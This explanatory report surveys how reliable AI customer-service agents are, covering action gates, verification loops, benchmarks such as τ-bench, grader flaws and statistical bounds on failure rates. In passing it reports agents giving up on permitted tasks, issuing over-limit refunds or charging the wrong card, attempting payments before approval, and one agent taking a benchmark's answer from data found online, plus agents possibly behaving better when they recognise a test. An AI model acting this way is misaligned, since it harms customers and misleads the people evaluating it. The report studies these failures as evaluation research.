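Finally, the verifiers worked very differently. A small model that judges its own proposals can repeat the misunderstanding that produced them, while a gate compares the call with the database. The gate also requires less computation. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier verifier that reads the whole conversation before each change, it needed 347 extra model calls over 250 airline runs and made the runs 74% longer on average. Their own gate checks a call within microseconds.

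### What agents do after a refusal

Agents often repeat a refused call unchanged. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Adding the explanation cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 over the same tasks. The success rate was 72.7% without checks, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Only the drop with bare refusals is statistically significant.

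With explanations, agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the refused action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable to the recovery rate in *The Verifier Tax*, which counts whole tasks. A low rate here doesn't necessarily mean the agents did badly, because many refused actions should never happen. If a customer asks for a refund on a stranger's order, the agent should drop the request, but this measure would count that as no recovery.

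Some refused calls need only a small correction. Sankar and colleagues later replayed the refusals and had software search for a permitted call close to the original. The software found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never saw the corrections, so the test doesn't show whether more tasks would have succeeded. A permitted correction might also differ from what the customer wanted.

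Other agents get stuck. On one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also note that their gates always explain a refusal. They didn't test the effect of the explanation separately, so part of their gain may come from it.

Blocking an agent's actions doesn't help when the agent fails to act. *Soteria* (2026) reports that, of the retail tasks that required a change, Claude Opus 4.6 running without any guard attempted the right kind of change in only 57%, and in 23 tasks it explicitly handed the customer to a human. In one exchange request, it identified the customer, found the order and looked up the product, then gave up after 11 tool calls, several of them repeats.

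*Soteria* gives the agent a formally checked plan that names the change to make and its arguments. With this plan, the same model made the required kind of change every time and needed 11 calls to complete that exchange. The success rate measures only whether the agent acted, so a task may still have ended incorrectly.

### Tests with stronger models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small or older models. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing current ones. It tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in a simulated shop whose customers try to talk the agent into forbidden actions. It also directly compared a gate written in ordinary code with a language model used as a verifier. A run counted as a failure if the agent took a forbidden action or didn't reach the correct final state.

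On average, the agents failed 39.3% of these runs without protection, 30.9% with the gate and 29.9% with the verifier. The verifier's slightly lower failure rate may be because it reads the conversation and can detect things that never reach the database. The verifier did worse than the gate on a combined measure, which gives credit for refusing an attack only to the extent that the agent also completes similar legitimate requests. The gate raised this score for all six models, by 8.6 points on average. The verifier raised it by 2.0 points on average but lowered it for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

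For the strongest models, the effects are hard to tell from chance. Opus 4.8 failed 28.2% of runs without protection, 26.7% with the gate and 25.3% with the verifier, a difference of three to five runs out of about 150.

It is also unclear how much stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would achieve, because Reddy and colleagues didn't test this. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives a partial answer, using a different benchmark. Three guardrails built into a common agent framework beat a defence in the system prompt by 2.8 to 7.7 points on each of six models. The guardrails turned 19.9% of failures into successes and had a false positive rate of 0.5%.

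None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may attempt fewer forbidden changes, so gates would have less to block, and they may recover better when a gate blocks them. The results for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are too uncertain to show which effect is larger.

### A verification loop in a commercial agent

A check can also send work back for correction before the agent delivers it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measures how much such a loop contributes to Leni, a business analyst agent sold by the company Dastidar heads. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Leni got 91.25% right, while its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 80.25% right with a minimal prompt.

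The loop works in four steps:

1. Claude edits and saves the workbook.
2. Ordinary spreadsheet software recalculates every formula.
3. A small model, trained for this purpose, compares the new values with the task.
4. If the small model flags a problem, Claude corrects the workbook and the check runs again.

Of the 11-point improvement, 9.5 points came from better prompting and the software around the model. The loop added the other 1.5 points, or six tasks. It ran on 397 tasks, 40 of which contained an error. The small model flagged 8 of those 40 and none of the 357 correct workbooks. Claude repaired 6 of the 8.

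Dastidar gives a formula for when such a check is worth having. Let *p* be the share of work that is right before the check, *c* the share of errors it catches and *r* the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. Let *f* be the share of correct work that it flags by mistake, and *b* the share of those false alarms that lead the agent to damage correct work. The share that is right afterwards is

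*p*′ = *p*(1 − *f b*) + (1 − *p*)*c r*.

The check helps only if (1 − *p*)*c r* is greater than *p f b*. In Leni's case, *f* was zero in the sample, and the gain was (40/397) × 0.20 × 0.75 ≈ 1.5%. Because correct work is much more common than errors, a few false alarms could cancel this gain. If the small model had flagged 5% of the correct workbooks and Claude had spoiled a third of those, the loss would also have been about 1.5%. A check can produce far more false alarms than that, as the baggage gate did with 40 wrong refusals out of 42.

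The choice of checker may also matter. When Claude checked its own workbooks, the loop rescued two tasks, compared with six when the small model checked them. This was a single run, and Dastidar didn't try another large model as the checker, so the small model's advantage could come from its independence or from its special training.

He also lists comparisons that he can't settle with his data. Differences below about 3 points are unresolved, because repeated runs vary by roughly that much. The loop's 1.5-point gain is below that threshold, so it might not reappear in a new comparison, even though the six repairs did happen. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that involve longer research tasks, Leni scored 75.2%. That score can't be distinguished from those of two rival agents, Genspark and Manus, and even a lead of about 8 points over OpenAI's Deep Research isn't statistically significant.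 The loop's share of the GAIA score, about one point, is measured against an internal estimate, so it can't be separated from the contribution of the other parts.

A company report had earlier given Leni's GAIA score as 77.6%. Dastidar withdrew that figure after finding that it counted the best of several attempts on some questions.

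## Repeated trials in simulated businesses

Most of the experiments with gates used τ-bench or a later version of it. These benchmarks simulate a whole business, so researchers can give an agent the same request many times and estimate how often it completes the work. The quality of the estimate depends on who plays the customer and how the benchmark decides whether a run succeeded.

### A shop with an answer key

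Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built each simulated business from four parts:

- a database, which for the shop holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and which the agent can reach only through 15 tools
- a policy document in ordinary language, of which the tools enforce only some rules
- a simulated customer, played by a language model that follows a private instruction
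- an answer key, with the changes a correct agent would make to the database and any figures it must tell the customer

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can have only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more, and she asks how much each would save. The correct result is a return of the bottle, no other change to the database, and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 somewhere in the agent's messages. The score of a run is

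*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output.

Here *r*_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and *r*_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Each is 0 otherwise. The agent may look up anything and use its own words, and no person has to read the conversation.

This comparison works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore revised the customers' instructions until they found no more ambiguities. To find them, they ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each shop task and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. Removing ambiguity makes the test less realistic, because real requests are often ambiguous. The customer with the leaking coffee machine may not know whether she wants a refund or a replacement, but a simulated customer's instruction has to specify this in advance.

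Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can also break a rule and still get a full score, because the database ends up the same whether or not the agent asks for the confirmation required before a return.

### The chance of succeeding every time

The retailer will receive the same kind of request again and again, so an average success rate isn't enough. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent ran a task *n* times and succeeded *c* times, the estimate is

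pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For an agent that succeeds in four of five runs, pass^3 is C(4, 3) / C(5, 3) = 4/10, or 40%. The more obvious calculation, (4/5)³ ≈ 51%, is too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once.

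Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, so its pass^3 is 60%. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass^3 is 0.6³ = 21.6%. The steady agent is more useful to the retailer because staff can take the kinds of request it fails in testing, whereas testing can't show which of the erratic agent's next runs will fail.

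A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. With three runs, it is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% for the erratic agent and still 60% for the steady one. This measure is useful for writing code, where a program can test several attempts and keep one that works, but less useful for refunds, where the first attempt may already have paid out the money.

If an agent's mean success rate is *m*, its pass^k is between *m*^*k*, the value when all tasks are equally hard for it, and *m*, the value when it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. This means that many of its failures were on the same tasks.

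Newer models still vary from run to run. *E-Bench* (2026) tests 11 models on multi-step tasks in simulated software products and counts a task as solved only if the model makes exactly the required changes to the data. Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 58.8% in all three. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 83.0% and 57.6%. Both models therefore solved more than a quarter of the tasks in some runs but not in others.

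### Fifty tasks at a payments company

τ-bench checks mainly how the records look at the end. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, also check what happened on the way. Most of the team works at the payments company Ant International, and they based 50 tasks on a large payments company's real procedures. The agent has to find its way through 789 documents, some of which are outdated or apply to other products. It also has to discover which of 601 business tools it needs. The simulated customer discloses information when the agent asks and has to approve specific transactions. The reference solutions take 112 tool calls on average, so these are much longer tasks than exchanging a pet bed.

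Each run has to pass three groups of checks:

- Goal checks establish whether the requested outcome happened, for example whether a supplier received the right sum on time.
- Process checks cover requirements along the way, such as an approval that has to come before a payment.
- Protection checks establish that the agent left alone whatever it wasn't supposed to touch.

A run is a strict success only if it passes all three checks. Ordinary programs run these checks and accept any sequence of actions that satisfies the requirements. Zhao and colleagues tested the programs on a reference solution for every task, on other correct solutions, and on runs with deliberate violations.

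One case shows why the process checks matter. A customer had $60 in an account and had to keep at least $20 there throughout. She owed her accountant $60 immediately and another $40 two minutes later. The agent paid the $60 at once, which emptied the account. Then a refund of $18.66 arrived, the agent posted a $50 correction that the customer was owed, and it paid the $40, which left $28.66. A comparison of final records would have missed the violation, because both payments had gone out and the closing balance was above $20. The process check caught it because the balance had been zero in between. The $20 minimum is an invariant, and a gate could have enforced it by blocking the first payment. The agent would then have had to find a permitted way to pay, and the reference solution proves that one existed.

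The table gives the results for five of the ten models tested. The last column is the cube of the strict success rate, which is the value to expect if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | Reached the goal | Strict success | Strict success in all three runs | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | One run per task | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
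| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 26.0% | 8.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 43.3% | 22.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% |

GPT-6 Sol's failures are partly, but far from fully, concentrated in particular tasks. The model solved 20 of the 50 tasks (40.0%) in all three runs, well above the 23.1% expected if every run had the same independent chance of success. Those tasks account for 60 of its 92 successes. The other 32 came from tasks it solved once or twice, so there were at least 16 such tasks, almost a third of the total. For these, a company could have learned little from a single trial about how the next would go. Claude Opus 5 had only one run per task, so the concentration of its failures can't be measured this way, and its lead of 2.7 points over GPT-6 Sol could easily be chance.

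The strongest models mostly failed by not reaching the goal. Claude Opus 5 broke a process or protection requirement in 2 of its 50 runs, and both of those runs also missed the goal. Weaker models more often reached the goal while breaking a requirement, as Qwen3.8-27B did in 14 of 150 runs. In eight of those 14, it tried to carry out a transaction before the customer had approved it. The tool refused, so those attempts moved no money, but the runs still count as failures.

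Zhao and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's strict success rate rose from 43.3% to 50.0% when it was given the applicable documents, and to 70.0% when the customer instead disclosed everything relevant in the opening message. The agent had more trouble getting the facts from the customer, and keeping to them, than finding the right policy.

### What two years of new models improved

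Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, used repeated runs to compare 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA and a part of τ-bench's airline. Besides the five unchanged runs of each task, they reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed field names and data formats. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

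- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness is how much of an agent's accuracy remains when the wording, the tools or the data formats change.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a constraint, and how much harm that does.

They measure consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p̂* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p̂* is the share of successful runs on each task. Five successes or five failures in five runs give 1, while three successes give 0.04. An agent that fails every run is therefore perfectly consistent, although its pass^k would be zero. This separates consistency from accuracy, but it also means that a high score alone is no reason to use an agent. Five runs are few for this measure, since an agent that succeeded at random half the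 time would still score 0.2 on average.

Recent models were clearly better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. They also broke fewer constraints. Consistency of outcomes remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many gave different results when the same instruction was worded differently.

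An agent's confidence is most useful to a company if it separates successes from failures, because staff can then review the cases where confidence is low. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse than older ones. The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

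That average leaves out safety because a good mean could hide a rare disaster. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from the logs of τ-bench's airline. One agent refunded $200 for a delay when the instructions allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A success rate counts these runs as failures, the same as runs in which the agent gives up.

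The Princeton results come from two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and include only 26 airline tasks. A language model judged the safety violations. Robustness to faults may have been near-perfect partly because the faults were mild, and weighting the dimensions differently could change the overall trend.

Somewhat newer models do well on average. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translates a later version of τ-bench into Japanese and repairs some of its tasks. The benchmark includes telecom support, where the agent has to guide customers through using their own tools. Over three runs per task, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 90.7% of airline runs, 84.5% of retail runs and 99.4% of telecom runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84.7%, 83.0% and 90.9%. Yano and colleagues don't report pass^3, so we can't tell from these averages how often a model succeeded in all three runs of the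 same task.

### When the answer key is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. They also ran all 50 for comparison. Every agent was clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks. Of the reliability measures, calibration improved most, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve.

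A wrong key also distorts pass^k. If no correct run can match the key, the agent fails the task every time, and it looks as if the agent can't handle that kind of request. The retailer should check whether the task has a solution before handing such requests over to its staff.

Researchers have revised τ-bench since then, but Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. In some of them, the customer's instructions don't specify which of several payment cards to use, but the answer key requires a particular one, so success depends on luck. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% in the English original to 77.8% in the Japanese version. The translation can't explain that gain, because the model did worse in Japanese on the airline tasks they didn't repair.

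Yano and colleagues also found a fault in how the benchmark calculates scores. The benchmark treated an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical problem, retried up to three times, and then dropped the run from the average. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave empty replies in half of its airline runs and still scored 93.3%. When they counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol was only two points, so the fault mainly inflates the scores of weak models. A company choosing a small model to save money could greatly overestimate its reliability.

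Answer keys for database questions have similar problems. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had an agent flag suspicious entries and SQL experts decide each case. They found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a 500-question part of the BIRD benchmark, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions with published answers in Spider 2.0-Snow. One question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. Another reference query swaps latitude and longitude. These percentages include ambiguous questions, so the reference query isn't necessarily wrong in every case.

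Jin and Zhu then corrected 100 BIRD questions and tested 16 agents again. Some moved as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from seventh place to first as its accuracy increased from 62% to 81%. With only 100 questions, two or three answers can change the order of agents with similar scores, so some of the changes in rank mean little, but CHESS's gain of 19 answers is too large to dismiss for that reason. A company choosing from the old ranking would have passed over the agent that did best on the corrected questions.

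### Graders that accept wrong work

A grading program can be too lenient even when its answer key is correct. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested for this by giving graders runs whose correctness they already knew. They made near-misses from each task's reference solution by leaving out one step or changing one value slightly. They also made harmless variants, for example by adding a lookup. A sound grader should reject every near-miss and accept every harmless variant.

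Of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, 89 passed this test. On 33 others, the grader accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near-misses for each task. An agent that skips a required step or gets one value wrong on those 33 tasks therefore has roughly an even chance of passing.

In the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes the database comparison on all 24 and receives full marks on 23. Some of these tasks are reasonable tests of whether an agent can refuse a forbidden request, but the grader can't distinguish a good explanation of the refusal from silence. A real customer would notice the difference. The airline experiments with gates should be read with caution for the same reason, since most of the successes in one test involved no change to the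 records.

No grader in this set rejected a harmless variant, so these errors raise the measured success rate. Faulty answer keys mostly lower it, but the two effects may not cancel out, because their sizes depend on the tasks and the agent.

The same audit found that 27 of 82 graders in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One of these graders checks a data-processing task by comparing five totals. It gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer", because the totals are still right. The retailer could make the same mistake if it tested its refund agent only by comparing the day's total refunds with the expected sum.

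### Models that grade models

A benchmark may use a language model as its judge when correct answers can be worded in different ways. MCP-Atlas does this for all 500 of its tasks, using a judge that compares each answer with a list of facts. When Zhang and colleagues submitted the same input twice at temperature zero, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40.

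When a company repeats a trial, an unstable judge can make the agent's results on a task look inconsistent even if the agent did exactly the same thing each time. The company can measure how often verdicts change by having the judge grade some saved runs twice.

Repeated grading doesn't reveal errors that the judge makes every time. In *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang collects evidence that models from different providers tend to make the same errors and that judges prefer answers they wrote themselves. In one study he cites, elaborately written wrong answers raised the judges' rate of confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%. A model that grades an agent may well share the agent's errors and mark them as correct.

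*Taxi* (2026) illustrates how much models' errors can overlap. Four models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek judged whether 2,737 warnings about possible software security flaws were real. All four were wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Almost half of the 574 came from one software project, but even without it, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65 if their errors had been independent.

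These models were not judging one another, and some warnings are harder than others. A wrong label would also look like a shared error, because four correct models would all be counted as wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to multiply error rates. If an agent and its judge each err in 10% of cases, the chance that both err is 1% only if their errors are independent, and it could be as high as 10%.

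### Do simulated customers behave like people?

Two studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. For the larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared these conversations with those of 31 simulators.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. An index from 0 to 100 measured how closely a customer's behaviour and judgements resembled those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

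Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates with simulated customers to those with people. The average gap was 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer and 17.2 points when GPT-5.1 did, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. A well-chosen simulator may therefore come close to people on this measure, even if its conversations don't read like theirs.

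The people also rated the service, and their ratings were only weakly related to the benchmark's score. The database comparison counts a completed order and a correct refusal as the same kind of success, and it doesn't measure how much effort the conversation required. Asking a model to give its opinion as a customer wasn't a good substitute for asking people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent too high overall, by 18% of the scale.

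Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct the estimate. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A retailer with many such customers could therefore misjudge how well the agent would serve them.

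In BizAgentBench, the choice of simulator mattered less. Qwen3.8-27B's strict success ranged from 30.7% to 36.0% with four different models as the customer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the results are fairly robust, but four simulators can produce similar results and all be more forthcoming than people. This is a serious concern because full disclosure raised another agent's success by 27 points in their own experiment. They instruct their simulator to reveal facts only when they become relevant, which should help, but they didn't test it against people.

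The participants in both human studies were also acting out assigned roles. Someone following a written instruction about a water bottle has no money at stake and knows what she is supposed to want. A real customer whose machine has leaked may be angrier and vaguer, or may have a reason to lie.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

An agent may also perform well because it has found or remembered the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a run on a different benchmark, where agents are supposed to reproduce scientific results. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the benchmark's data online, noted that the data were for benchmarking AI agents, and used the result it needed without reproducing anything.

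An agent in a simulated shop usually can't search the web, but τ-bench's tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. That would raise their scores without making them better at serving a retailer's customers. An agent that recognises a test might also follow the rules more carefully than it would at work. The case with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that an agent can recognise a benchmark, but not how often doing so changes its behaviour.

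Rabanser and colleagues recommend replacing fixed lists of tasks with generators that can rename fields, reorder results and inject faults. The retailer could also write tasks from its own recent requests, which no public benchmark contains. It could include vague requests by listing several acceptable outcomes in the answer key, and have staff play some of the customers. It would still need to test the grader with near-misses, such as a refund for the grinder instead of the coffee machine, and with an agent that does nothing.

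## What a sample of runs can establish

Suppose the retailer writes 300 test cases from its past requests and runs the refund agent once on each, and reviewers find no mistakes. The agent may still fail on other requests, but the sample supports an upper limit on its failure rate if the runs are independent and the test cases are drawn at random from the requests the agent will handle.

### The bound after a clean test

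If the agent fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 2%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be only 0.2%, so a failure rate of 2% is hard to believe after such a test. By convention, statisticians rule out every *p* that gives the result a chance below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so the bound is

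*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300 this is 0.99%, so the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The bound is about 3/*n*. The 95% means that the method gives a correct limit in at least 95% of samples. The probability that this particular agent is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the retailer knew about the agent beforehand.

| Failure rate to support, at 95% confidence | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
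|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%. With 30 failures in 1,000 runs, the observed rate is 3% and the bound is about 4%.

The company has to decide on the number of runs in advance. Suppose it changes the prompt after every failure and starts again, until some version completes 300 runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is 1% and none of the changes affects it, each version still has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 63%. The version that passes needs a fresh sample before the company quotes a bound on its failure rate.

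The graders also have to notice the failures. If they overlook half of them, the bound doubles.

### Failure rates too low to test

An agent can complete 30,000 test runs in parallel, but someone has to check the results, which takes about 2,500 hours at five minutes per run. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't especially low, because a retailer with 1,000 requests a day would see an average of one failure every ten days.

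Aircraft engineers have faced a much harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours and concluded that testing can't establish such rates. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a thousand copies running side by side would need more than a century to reach that total.

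Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that a tester who starts with no knowledge of a system, and sees it work for some period without failure, can expect only about a 50% chance that it will work for another period of the same length. The same is true of runs. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at the start, then after *n* clean runs the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

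(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 300 clean runs, the chance of another 300 is 301/601, or about 50%. The bound of 1% looks less reassuring in this light.

The usual reply is that people know something about a system before they test it. For example, the retailer may have a proof that its gate blocks refunds above an order's price. Suppose its engineers think there is a 50% chance that all of the proof's assumptions hold, which would make the failure rate for this rule zero. If any assumption is false, they consider every failure rate equally likely. They then need 18 runs without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, compared with 29,955 if they had no proof and considered every rate equally likely from the start.

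Most of that saving comes from the second part of their belief, which implies that a broken gate would fail often enough for a few runs to expose it. But a broken gate might fail only in rare cases, such as when two refunds on one order arrive at the same moment. If a broken gate would fail on 1 request in 1,000, the engineers need 2,943 clean runs to be 95% sure that theirs isn't broken. Testing one request at a time would never expose a fault that occurs only when two refunds arrive together.

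Prior evidence can replace a lot of testing, but the result is only as reliable as the company's understanding of how its proof might be wrong. The company starts with no proof that the agent understood the request.

### Running the same tasks again

Benchmarks often reach a large number of runs by repeating a small number of tasks. If an agent runs each of 50 tasks ten times, the 500 outcomes aren't independent, because some tasks are harder for it than others. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two runs of the same task. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. For estimating the average failure rate, *K* runs of one task are then worth about

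*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses this formula for correlated answers to one question. With *K* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, ten runs are worth 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8, and the whole test is worth about 91 independent runs instead of 500. More repetition hardly helps, since even an unlimited number of runs per task would bring the total only to 100. One run on each of 100 different tasks would provide as much information about the average. Repeated runs are still necessary for pass^k, which measures whether the agent succeeds every time.

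If all 500 runs were clean, the formula for independent runs would give a bound of 0.6%. Using 91 runs in the formula instead of 500 gives 3.2%, but this is only a rough guide because the correction applies to averages. *ρ* also can't be estimated from a clean test, because there are no failures to compare. Counting each task once is the cautious choice and gives a bound of 5.8%.

The correction is simpler when some runs fail. An Anthropic report by Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related test items, according to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). If every task has the same number of runs, this amounts to averaging the results for each task and treating the 50 averages as the sample.

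Different tasks can also fail together. If a payment service goes down for an hour, every refund in that hour may fail. Pan and colleagues note that failure counts in field records can vary more than they would if failures were independent. A sample from one week without such outages would overstate the agent's reliability over a year.

### The mix of requests and the cost of failures

A bound applies only to the mix of requests in the sample. Reliability engineers call this mix the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in actual use. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of simple requests wrong and 10% of requests involving two similar orders. If requests involving similar orders make up 5% of the total, the overall failure rate is about 1%. If their share rises to 20% after Christmas, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

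The retailer can prepare for this by estimating a rate *p*ᵢ for each kind of request and weighting it by that kind's share *w*ᵢ:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

A company that estimates the failure rate separately for each kind of request can calculate a new overall rate when the mix of requests changes. But each kind needs its own sample. Twenty runs without a failure on gift-card refunds support only an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate for those refunds, however many other requests the test includes.

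A failure rate also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose 2% of requests end in a mistake that costs $20, and one request in 10,000 ends with the agent emailing a customer list to a stranger, which costs $50,000. The common mistake costs an average of 40 cents per request, and the rare one costs $5. A test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of not including the rare failure. In that case, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss from it could be anything from nothing to $50 per request.

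The test therefore estimates the smaller loss well but gives very little information about the larger one. A gate that blocks customer data from going to unknown addresses protects against the larger loss better than another few thousand test runs would.

### HIP-LLM, a Bayesian alternative

HIP-LLM, a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, combines the operational profile with prior knowledge. It groups tasks into domains and subdomains. For the retailer, refunds could be a domain, with gift cards and card payments as subdomains. The method models the success rates within a domain as draws from a shared distribution, so results for card payments also affect the estimate for gift cards. This helps when a subdomain has few runs, but it could mislead the retailer if gift-card refunds go through a different tool with faults of its own. HIP-LLM treats separate domains as independent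 and weights its estimates by the operational profile.

Besides a failure rate, the method estimates the chance that the next *m* tasks will all succeed. For a single kind of task, the calculation is short. Suppose the retailer's prior knowledge is worth *a* earlier clean runs, on top of the assumption that every rate was equally plausible before them. After *n* clean test runs, the chance is

(*a* + *n* + 1) / (*a* + *n* + *m* + 1).

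After 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 all succeed is 23% if *a* is 0 and 50% if *a* is 700.

People in the company may disagree about *a*, and the test can't resolve the disagreement. HIP-LLM therefore accepts a range of priors and reports a range of results, in this case 23% to 50%. This is more honest than choosing one prior and hiding the choice, but it doesn't help if everyone in the company set the range of priors too narrowly.

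The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session and is independent of the others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. The retailer could come close to meeting this assumption by treating each customer's case as one task and clearing the agent's memory afterwards. Even then, a refund in one case changes the records the agent reads in the next.

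### Conformal methods

The methods described so far estimate how often an agent fails. Conformal methods instead use a sample to set a rule that is applied to each case and keeps the error rate below a chosen level. For example, the rule can determine how many candidate answers to show a user, or how confident an agent must be before it answers.

Mouzouni's version works with any model that can answer a question several times:

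1. Collect a calibration set of *n* questions for which someone can tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. Ask the model each question ten times, group the answers that mean the same, and rank the groups by size.
3. Give each question a score, which is the rank of the first correct answer. The score is 1 if the most frequent answer is correct.
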